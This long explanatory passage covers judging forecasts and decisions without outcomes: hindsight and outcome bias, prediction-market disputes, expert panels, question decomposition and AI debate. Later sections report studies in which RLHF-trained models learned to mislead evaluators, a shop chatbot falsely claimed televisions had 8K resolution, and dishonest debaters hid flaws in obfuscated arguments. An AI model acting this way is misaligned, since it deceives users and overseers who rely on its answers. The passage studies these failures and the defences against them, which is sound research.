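A judge who decides later usually knows what happened in the meantime. That knowledge is the reason for waiting, but it can distort the verdict when the question is how likely something was, or how sensible a decision was, given what people knew at the time.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the first problem, hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people a short account of a little-known conflict, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. Some readers learned nothing about the ending, and others read that one of the four had occurred. All of them estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. Readers who did not know the ending put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked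 people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the bias persisted. Chen and colleagues closely repeated that experiment in 2021 and found the bias again.

A panel's hindsight bias can leave a reporter's incentive to be honest intact. Suppose a panel will judge, after a war, how likely a British victory was beforehand. Knowing the outcome pulls the panel about a third of the way towards it, so the panel says 57% if the British win and 22% if they don't. A reporter who answers before the war and believes 34% expects an average verdict of 0.34 × 57% + 0.66 × 22%, which is about 34%. The panel will be biased whichever way the war ends, but the reporter can't tell the direction in advance, so still does best by reporting 34%.

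This protection is gone if the reporter also knows the outcome. If a historian is asked today how foreseeable the 2008 financial crisis was, and the answer will be scored against a panel's in 2036, the historian can expect the panel to exaggerate how foreseeable it was and would score better by exaggerating too.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In one case from Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's 1988 study, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants knew everything the surgeon had known, yet they rated the decision higher when the man survived than when he died. Even people who said that outcomes should not affect such ratings were influenced by them. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with nearly 700 people and found a larger effect.

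Outcome bias is the more serious of the two for deferred evaluation, because its direction is often predictable. Suppose a foundation makes two grants that a panel would rate at 70 out of 100 each if it did not know the results. Once it knows them, the panel rates a success at 90 and a failure at 50. One grant is safe, with a 90% chance of success. The other is a long shot with a 10% chance, worth making because success would be so valuable. A reporter paid to predict the ratings does best by reporting 86 for the safe grant and 54 for the long shot, although the two decisions were equally good. If the foundation followed these reports, it would stop funding long shots.

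One remedy is to hide the result from the panel and show it only what the foundation knew when it made the grant. This works for a small grant to an obscure laboratory, but not for a famous success or a public scandal, which the judges will already know about. Hiding the result also discards the information the organiser gained by waiting. The organiser can avoid part of this conflict by putting separate questions to different judges. Those who know everything that happened since can judge whether the grant did any good, while those who have seen only the original file are better placed to say whether it was a sensible bet.

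### Votes that decide who gets paid

Judges can also have money at stake. On the website Polymarket, people bet on events by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens. When traders dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and those with more tokens have more votes. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake.

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes one dispute, over the Venezuelan presidential election of 2024, on which people had traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Official information pointed to Maduro and credible reporting to the opposition. The token holders settled on the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, though Maduro stayed in office, and some traders complained that the vote had ignored the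 rules and stolen their money. Few of the facts that mattered to the vote were in doubt. The voters had to choose which kind of source counted, and a trader who had studied Venezuelan politics for years might still have had no idea what they would choose.

A second dispute raised doubts about the voters. In March 2025, users had put about $7 million into a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The token holders voted yes, although the two governments had not announced an agreement and did not sign one until 30 April. Press reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder using several accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result was not what its users had expected, but refused to refund them.

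Whatever the motives in that case, the rules allow a conflict of interest. In *When prediction markets fail*, the venture capital firm a16z crypto objects that large UMA holders may vote on contracts they have bet on, which undermines trust even if they vote fairly. The firm favours using AI systems as judges instead. The penalty for voting with the minority is a weak deterrent. If a voter holds $1 million in tokens and would lose 0.1% of them for a losing vote, the penalty is $1,000, one-fiftieth of a $50,000 bet on yes.

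The penalty also gives voters without a bet a reason to follow the others. They lose tokens for disagreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right, so they are like reporters in a peer prediction scheme. If they expect a very large token holder to vote yes, voting yes becomes the safe choice.

Kleros, another system for settling disputes, draws its jurors at random from a pool. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, uses it for some customer complaints, such as those about unauthorised withdrawals, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. Random selection makes it harder for someone with a stake in a case to judge it. An organiser could also bar anyone with a stake from voting, which is easy with a panel of five known researchers but very hard when the voters are anonymous accounts.

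### Votes before discussion, and tests of the panel

Independent voting takes little effort, and the case for it is partly arithmetic. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five experts, that rises to about 94%. If the others follow whoever speaks first, the panel is right 80% of the time, however many members it has.

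But discussion sometimes helps, as when one member has noticed a test result that the others overlooked. Bertens and colleagues found no good evidence on whether group decisions or separate ones are more accurate. A panel can use both if its members vote privately, discuss the case and vote again, and the organiser keeps both sets of votes. In the Delphi method, a structured version of this, experts answer separately, learn how the others answered and may then revise their answers. The method features in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014), which deals with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease.

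Private votes also show how divided the panel was. Among the 58 medical studies that described their categories, 25 let the panel express degrees of certainty and 33 allowed only "present" or "absent". Degrees of certainty are much better for scoring a reporter, because a bare majority vote can reward exaggeration even when every panellist reasons well.

None of this helps with mistakes that all the members share. To find those, an organiser has to test the panel on questions whose answers are known or will become known, preferably mixed in with the others so that the members can't treat them differently. If a panel gets 85 of 100 such questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 78% and 92%. A test of this size is enough to reject a bad panel, but not to choose between two decent ones.

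The pattern of mistakes matters more to a reporter than the total number, and it can show up in fairly small samples. The judge in the theoretical example accepts 35% of false claims that sound plausible and 5% of those that sound odd, so among 25 false claims of each kind, the judge would make about nine mistakes on the plausible ones and one on the odd ones. The organiser could then correct for the two rates separately, or warn the panel. But somebody must first think of sorting the claims by how plausible they sound, and a panel may have many other biases that nobody has thought to look for.

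Test questions also have to resemble the questions that matter. Most forecasting questions that settle within a year or two have a clear criterion and a public source, and a panel can do well on them by reading carefully. The Othello question requires judging what would have happened, and the same panel may be much less reliable at that. Medical researchers can sometimes get closer to a fair test by obtaining a definitive diagnosis for some of the patients the panel has judged. The nearest equivalent for the council would have been to pick a few of its counterfactual questions at random after the vote and pay someone to run the experiments.

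## Splitting a question into parts that can be settled

Building the Othello player would take considerable resources and settle one question. Splitting the question into smaller claims may let us use evidence that already exists, but somebody still has to judge what those claims imply about Othello.

### What remains of the Othello question

Even if all the smaller claims about self-play programs at chess, shogi and Go turn out favourably, people can still disagree about Othello. A sceptic might point out that one move in Othello can change the colour of discs all over the board, which may make positions harder to evaluate. An optimist might reply that the board has only 64 squares, against 361 points in Go. They agree on every fact that has been checked and disagree only about the linking judgement.

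The organiser can narrow the gap by adding claims, for example that a self-play program had mastered another game in which one move can change much of the board. The judge then has to decide how closely that game resembles Othello. This is easier, but still a matter of opinion.

### Two forecasters with the same score

An example shows why the score does not measure the linking judgement. Two forecasters consider a main claim that nobody can settle and an indicator, which is an event that bears on the claim and can be settled.

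| Probability of | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim | 50% | 25% |
| The indicator, if the main claim is true | 80% | 90% |
| The indicator, if the main claim is false | 40% | 50% |
| The indicator overall | 60% | 60% |
| The main claim, once the indicator has occurred | 67% | 38% |
| The main claim, once the indicator has failed to occur | 25% | 6% |

The first forecaster expects the indicator with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the second with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. Both report 60%, so both lose 0.16 if the indicator occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. But if the indicator occurs, one of them will think the main claim is probably true and the other will think it is probably false.

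Adding more indicators does not fix this. Ten yes-or-no indicators can turn out in 1,024 ways, and a scoring rule can reward a forecaster for predicting which combination will occur. But no outcome tests the forecaster's opinion of what each combination would imply about the main claim.

A judge, such as an expert panel, can supply the missing step, but the reporter then has a reason to predict how the judge will do so. Suppose the judge will see whether the indicator occurred and then reason like the first forecaster. The second forecaster expects an average verdict of 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%, or 50%, so she does best by reporting 50%, even though she thinks the claim is 25% likely.

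The organiser could instead test the linking step on similar questions that have outcomes. Forecasters could see a self-play program's results on some board games and predict whether it learned another game that somebody had tried to teach it. Their scores would depend on how well they reason from one game to another. The organiser would still have to assume that Othello is like the games in the test.

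### How errors add up

Splitting a question also gives the judge more chances to go wrong. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, the judge gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get all ten right 95% of the time, the judge would need to be 99.5% accurate on each.

These errors mostly push the verdict towards "no". If the main claim is true only when all ten steps are true, the judge will accept a true claim 60% of the time. To accept a claim with one false step, the judge has to miss that step and get the other nine right, which happens about 3% of the time. A reporter who gives the main claim a 70% chance of being true therefore expects a "yes" only 43% of the time, and has a reason to report a lower number if it is scored on the verdict. This error is predictable and comes from the structure of the argument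 rather than from any prejudice of the judge.

Other structures are much safer. If nine separate lines of evidence all point to the right answer and the judge follows the majority, a judge who misreads each line 5% of the time will be wrong about 3 times in 100,000. So an organiser should prefer sub-questions that each give some independent support to the answer over a chain in which every step must be right.

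### Choosing the sub-questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure for finding informative sub-questions. Their main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first stated their probability of extinction. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability, and estimated the new probability if each event happened. Most interviews produced a sequence of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

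A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. One warning sign was that AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life. The finished question listed several ways this could happen by 2030, such as asset freezes by AI systems that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The writers adjusted such thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain, because a question is not very informative if everyone can guess the answer.

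A question's value is how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. A question about an event that would multiply the risk a hundredfold has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues express the value as the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty about the main question that the answer would remove on average. A score of 100% means the answer would settle the main question, and 0% means it would change nothing. If we measure uncertainty by entropy, the usual measure in information theory, the indicator in the example of the two forecasters would remove about 12% of the first one's uncertainty and 13% of the second's.

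Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions at about a minute each, and members of the research team who knew the experts' views helped to narrow the list. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in the shorter list. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The best of the 13, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. Nine of the 13 scored higher than the best popular question, which scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

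Some of this advantage may come from how the questions were selected. The eight people who judged the shorter list had also given the quick ratings that shaped it, while the popular questions were selected only for their popularity. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Several high scores depended on one person with a strong opinion, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it.

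The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, though only four to six of them answered each question. The table shows the factor by which each group's probability of extinction would change if an event happened, where 1 means no change.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of finance, voting or travel, by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
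| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| AI systems make purchases autonomously, by 2030 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Investment in AI is high and signs of safety are poor, by 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The groups started far apart, at 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts, so the superforecasters could reach a large factor more easily. That does not explain the second row, where the same news would make one group more worried and the other slightly less. The exact figures mean little with so few experts, but *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which describes a related project, also found that the most informative questions for worried and sceptical participants were fairly distinct. The worried group's questions mostly concerned alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' questions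 concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. In many cases, investigating one group's uncertainties would not persuade the other.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's decomposition of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. Comparing the two sets of probabilities shows whether the two people disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean, but not which of them is right.

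The measure has the same limit, because it is calculated from the forecasters' own linking judgements. If they are wrong about what an event would imply, they may rank a useless question first. The survey software prompted people to revise numbers that contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives extinction 25% and an event 60% cannot consistently give extinction more than 42% if the event happens. But both forecasters' numbers in the earlier example are consistent, so this check would not flag them.

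McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. This would be a useful test of whether people know their own reasoning, but they could faithfully follow a mistaken rule. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction with and without each of four indicators. Those forecasts make the linking judgement explicit, but the series runs until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes rewarding forecasters sooner by paying them to predict how informative others will find a question. The reward then depends on the accepted view of the link, even if that view is wrong.

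### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Decomposition is also a natural way to check what AI systems write. A checker splits a long answer into separate statements, looks for evidence on each one, and reports how many the evidence supports.

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when most statements are true. Suppose an answer contains 40 statements, one of them false, and the checker judges each one correctly 95% of the time, roughly the accuracy Bosse and colleagues estimate for their automated system for settling forecasting questions. It will probably catch the false statement, but it will also reject about two true ones, so only about a third of the statements it rejects will be false. The overall score can also mislead, because an answer with 39 true statements out of 40 scores 97.5% even if its conclusion rests entirely on the false one.

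An answer can also mislead when every statement in it is true. A summary might say that 90% of patients recovered within two weeks of taking a drug, that few had side effects, and that doctors in 12 countries prescribe it. If 90% of untreated patients also recover within two weeks, the summary gives no reason to think the drug works. But a checker who takes the statements one at a time will approve them all.

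Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into this problem in 2020 when they had people argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a judge. Under their early rules, the honest side had to challenge one particular claim, but sometimes every claim was correct. So they let either side also take up the question of which answer was better, given everything said in that round. In the drug example, the honest side could use this question to point out the missing comparison. The linking judgement then becomes another thing the judge has to decide and can get wrong.

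### Splitting questions to make forecasts

Decomposition may help a forecaster think through a question, as well as helping a judge assess answers. Bosse and colleagues took 500 questions about current events and had a language model write three to five sub-questions for each. A second model, GPT-5, researched and forecast the sub-questions, and a third, Gemini 3 Pro, used the results to forecast the original question. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

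The evidence for this improvement is moderate. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely, and the method with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions. The gain came from better calibration, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not. Some of the gain may also come from more searching, or from fresher news, since the research on the sub-questions took place two days after the main research.

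Each of these questions had an outcome, which tested the final forecast as a whole, including the step from the sub-questions back to the original question. The experiment suggests that a language model can make that step usefully when the question is about current events. It does not provide a way to score the step on a question like the Othello one.

### Debate

Debate repeatedly breaks an argument into parts until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer. One system gives an answer and splits the argument for it into parts, its opponent picks a part to attack, and the first system splits that part further. The judge decides only the last dispute, and the winner receives the reward.

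*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that one function in the change returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second objects to the step that calls a library (ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live program uses a different version. A person can quickly check which version the program uses without reading the rest of the code.

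If each round halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. The judge makes one decision instead of 1,024, so the small errors in the previous example do not add up. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a person can follow may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own version is short, so the debaters examine only one path through it. But the method works only if the honest debater can tell at each split which part contains the flaw.

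### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that had to contain an error, although neither side knew where it was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they studied.

Prime numbers give the simplest example. Quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime and splits this into two claims, that the number has no factor below some value and that it has none above that value. The honest debater knows that one of the two is false but not which one. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits the chosen claim again.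 The dispute ends with a tiny range of numbers that almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that require finding factors. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. In these, the debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater ends up with many false claims to build on, each of which sounds like something an honest debater would say.

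The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics that had already reached 20 or 30 claims when only partly written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side, a requirement they consider probably unreasonable. Experts may also believe something because of long experience with similar problems, and may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

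They conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, a randomly chosen path has a 0.1% chance of reaching it, so nearly 700 debates are needed for an even chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, seven debates are enough for an even chance of finding a flaw.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

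Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In each round, the prover gains if the estimates for the new subclaims imply that the previous estimate was off in the direction the prover said, and loses if they imply it was off in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

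Suppose the prover splits a false claim into eight subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 7/8 probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 1/8 if the subclaim is true, which happens seven times out of eight, and loses 7/8 if it is false. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

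The main theorem has two parts. First, for any prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward close to a limit proportional to how often the prover answers the original question correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computing than the prover if each split has few parts, because each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's computing by about eight. Second, a prover that answers correctly can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, provided it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable.

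Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot cause a large doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a number fixed in advance. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, so doubts of 5% about each step can add up to 50%. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so the same doubts add up to at most 20%. With three rounds of splitting, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ³, which is 64 for the studies and 1,000 for the chain.

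Only the prover's guarantee depends on stability. If a true claim has no argument that is stable enough, the estimator can cast doubt on many steps at once and the protocol will reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. The stability requirement would exclude many delicate mathematical proofs, and they suggest using machine-checked proofs in those cases. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

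The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one using the correct answers, so nobody could follow that procedure in practice, and training would have to find such an estimator by other means. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol did not solve the examples from her work with Christiano. She noted that a judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest ones. She also thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

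Two further assumptions matter more for questions without outcomes. The proof treats human judgement in the last round as correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. It also assumes a rule that computes the answer to each claim from the answers to its subclaims. When the claim is that a computer carried out 1,024 steps correctly, the rule is obvious, because the whole is correct if both halves are. Nobody has such a rule for inferring an answer about Othello from answers about chess, shogi and Go. Somebody would have to choose one, and the prover would then earn its reward by giving the answer that rule implies.

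## Experiments that train models on better-informed judgement

The proofs about debate assume that training finds good strategies and that the final judge is right. Researchers have also trained models with imperfect judges. In the most useful experiments, they varied what the judge knew, then compared the trained model's answers with facts they had not used to reward it.

Most of this work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making language models more helpful. People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Further training then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The ratings are judgements, often made in a few minutes by people with little chance to check the answer.

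### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a story of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. They could read the story and run the program, but did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

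| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

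In the programming experiment, the pressure came from the reward. Evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in its set. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

The evaluators also stated how confident they were, but their bonus did not follow a proper scoring rule. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues chose this bonus to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

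Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran one of the story settings with the original code and found two serious problems. The training software cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Since the model usually could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it, arguing more persuasively was almost the only way to raise the reward.

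They then gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, switched to a newer base model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased.

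The critics did not repeat the human study or the other two settings. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if similar faults explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply included in the post, the original team says that shortening long texts is common where computing power is limited. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators have no time to check a long article.

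Even if that defence holds, the story result applies only to training in which the reward contains almost no information about correctness. We cannot infer from it how often ordinary training has the same result. The corrected run also does not isolate the value of a better-informed judge, because it gave the full story to the model as well as the judge.

### Rating advice after its consequences

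Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared training runs that differed in what the judge knew. They simulated a shop where a chatbot advises customers on three products of the same kind, such as televisions. Each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the list of features, sometimes with an entry missing, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and ends the conversation by buying one product or none.

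This gives every conversation a true utility. The utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy lacks the required feature. If the product is suitable, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable television is available for $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge. For each of 10,000 training examples, it compared two conversations and picked the better one. In the ordinary version, it did this as soon as the customer decided. In the version that Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it was first given the outcome, such as whether the new television had the required resolution.

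When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and utility became positive. In one example, no television on offer had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none did. Simulated advice on restaurants and university courses gave similar results.

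To test whether this held for people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained one way and ten used a chatbot trained the other way. All of them rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

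| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A shop would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot based on the first ratings, but the second ratings differed by more than a full point. This is good evidence that waiting can improve a judgement, although there were only ten scenarios and each requirement was easy to check. The participants rated the finished chatbots but did not supply the training feedback, so the experiment does not show how well hindsight ratings from people would work as a reward.

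Training only on the shop also had some effect on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.50.

Waiting for real customers to live with their purchases would be slow, and letting an assistant give harmful advice to learn from the damage would be wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, and they argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to imagine its consequences, and the advice influences what they imagine. A simulator can predict the consequences without seeing the conversation, so although it may be wrong about a television, the assistant can't cause that error by describing the television favorably.

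Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, and the judge's rating equals the utility it believes the customer received. If the chatbot lies and the customer buys the set at the lowest price, an immediate judge who believes the lie gives a rating of 1. Now suppose a simulator gets such features wrong 20% of the time. The lie then scores 1 when the simulator is wrong and −1 when it is right, for an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so it scores higher than the lie as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time.

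But this holds only if the simulator's mistakes have no pattern. If it wrongly lists every television of one brand as 8K, the chatbot earns the full reward each time it repeats that falsehood. Any predictable error like this can lead training to push the chatbot towards products that the simulator overrates.

A shop is also easier to simulate than many settings because the consequences of a purchase follow from a list of features. Judging advice about a tax reform this way would require simulating years of economic history, and the simulator's builders' assumptions about taxes would affect every verdict.

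### Learning careful verdicts from quick ones

Careful judgements take a lot of time and effort, whether or not they come late. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce the number needed. They planned to collect a few careful judgements and many quick ones, then train a model to predict the careful ones. A quick judgement takes little effort and often gets much of the answer right. If a model could learn when a person's first impression would hold up after further thought, it would need few careful judgements.

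More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In one, they compared quantities without looking them up, for example judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether political statements were true, with a search engine to help. They gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice, taking up to about four minutes in total for a quantity and eight for a statement.

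The table shows the average squared error of different predictions, measured against people's final probabilities. For the third row, the researchers withheld about 97% of the final judgements from the training data.

| Prediction | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, all training judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, few careful judgements | 0.112 | 0.127 |
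| The correct answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average response, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

With few careful judgements, the best method reduced the error by 19% on quantities but only 7% on political statements. With all the careful judgements, it reduced the error on quantities by 29%.

The fourth row matters more for deferred evaluation. A reporter who knew every correct answer and stated it with certainty would have scored much worse than one who always answered 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. Such a reporter could do well only by using the truth to predict what people usually said about true and false claims. On quantities, even these predictions were less accurate than those of the best method, which did not know the answers but had other people's judgements of the same question.

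Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test of the idea. The careful judgements were only slightly more accurate than the quick ones, partly because people did not have to use the extra time. Differences in skill between people were hard to separate from chance. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models to learn to recognise hard questions from their wording. The team had also asked researchers how useful various machine-learning papers were for their own work, a question that no outcome would settle, but too few volunteers took part.

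The research organisation Ought ran the project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later discontinued the website that collected the judgements. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes the work as a possible step towards "distillation", in which fast models learn to predict human judgements that become more careful as people receive more help. Ought studied how to provide that help in a separate project on breaking up difficult reasoning tasks.

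Reward models now routinely predict human verdicts, and one in Wen and colleagues' experiment came close to the 2018 plan. It was trained on verdicts from an earlier study, which had told evaluators to do their best and set no time limit. Yet after a language model was trained against this reward model, people accepted 65% of the language model's wrong answers, up from 41%. The earlier evaluators had several kinds of help in checking an argument against the story, according to Chandna and colleagues, while the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument. A predictor trained on careful verdicts also needs the evidence behind them.

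### Rewarding answers that help to predict others

The peer prediction scheme of Qiu, Carroll and Allen works without a knowledgeable judge. In a talk, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the correct answer is four, because the trip around the circle adds a turn. The puzzle appeared in the American college admission test in 1982 with the wrong official answer.

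A layperson could ask each of two people for an answer and for a prediction of the other's answer, then trust the one who predicts better. Suppose the correct answer is four, but most people say three. Someone who knows it is four can also guess that most people will say three, while someone who believes it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

This simple version depends on both people being honest. If the organiser pays them for predicting each other and for being hard to predict, the best strategy is to make an honest prediction but answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask only for an answer and leave the predictions to a third party, the predictor. A reporter earns more if its answer helps the predictor to guess what another reporter said:

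reward = ln(probability after reading the answer) − ln(probability before)

If the answer raises the predictor's probability for the other reporter's actual words from 25% to 50%, the reward is 0.69. If it instead lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is −0.92.

This version has problems too. A reporter earns nothing for a fact that no other reporter knows and that has no bearing on what the others say. The reporters and the predictor might also collude. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group to address both problems, but in the talk they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

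In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction, with a predictor of only 135 million parameters, to rank answers from four copies of the original model, one of which had instructions to deceive. Finally, they trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, rewarding it for preferring the higher-ranked one. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly.

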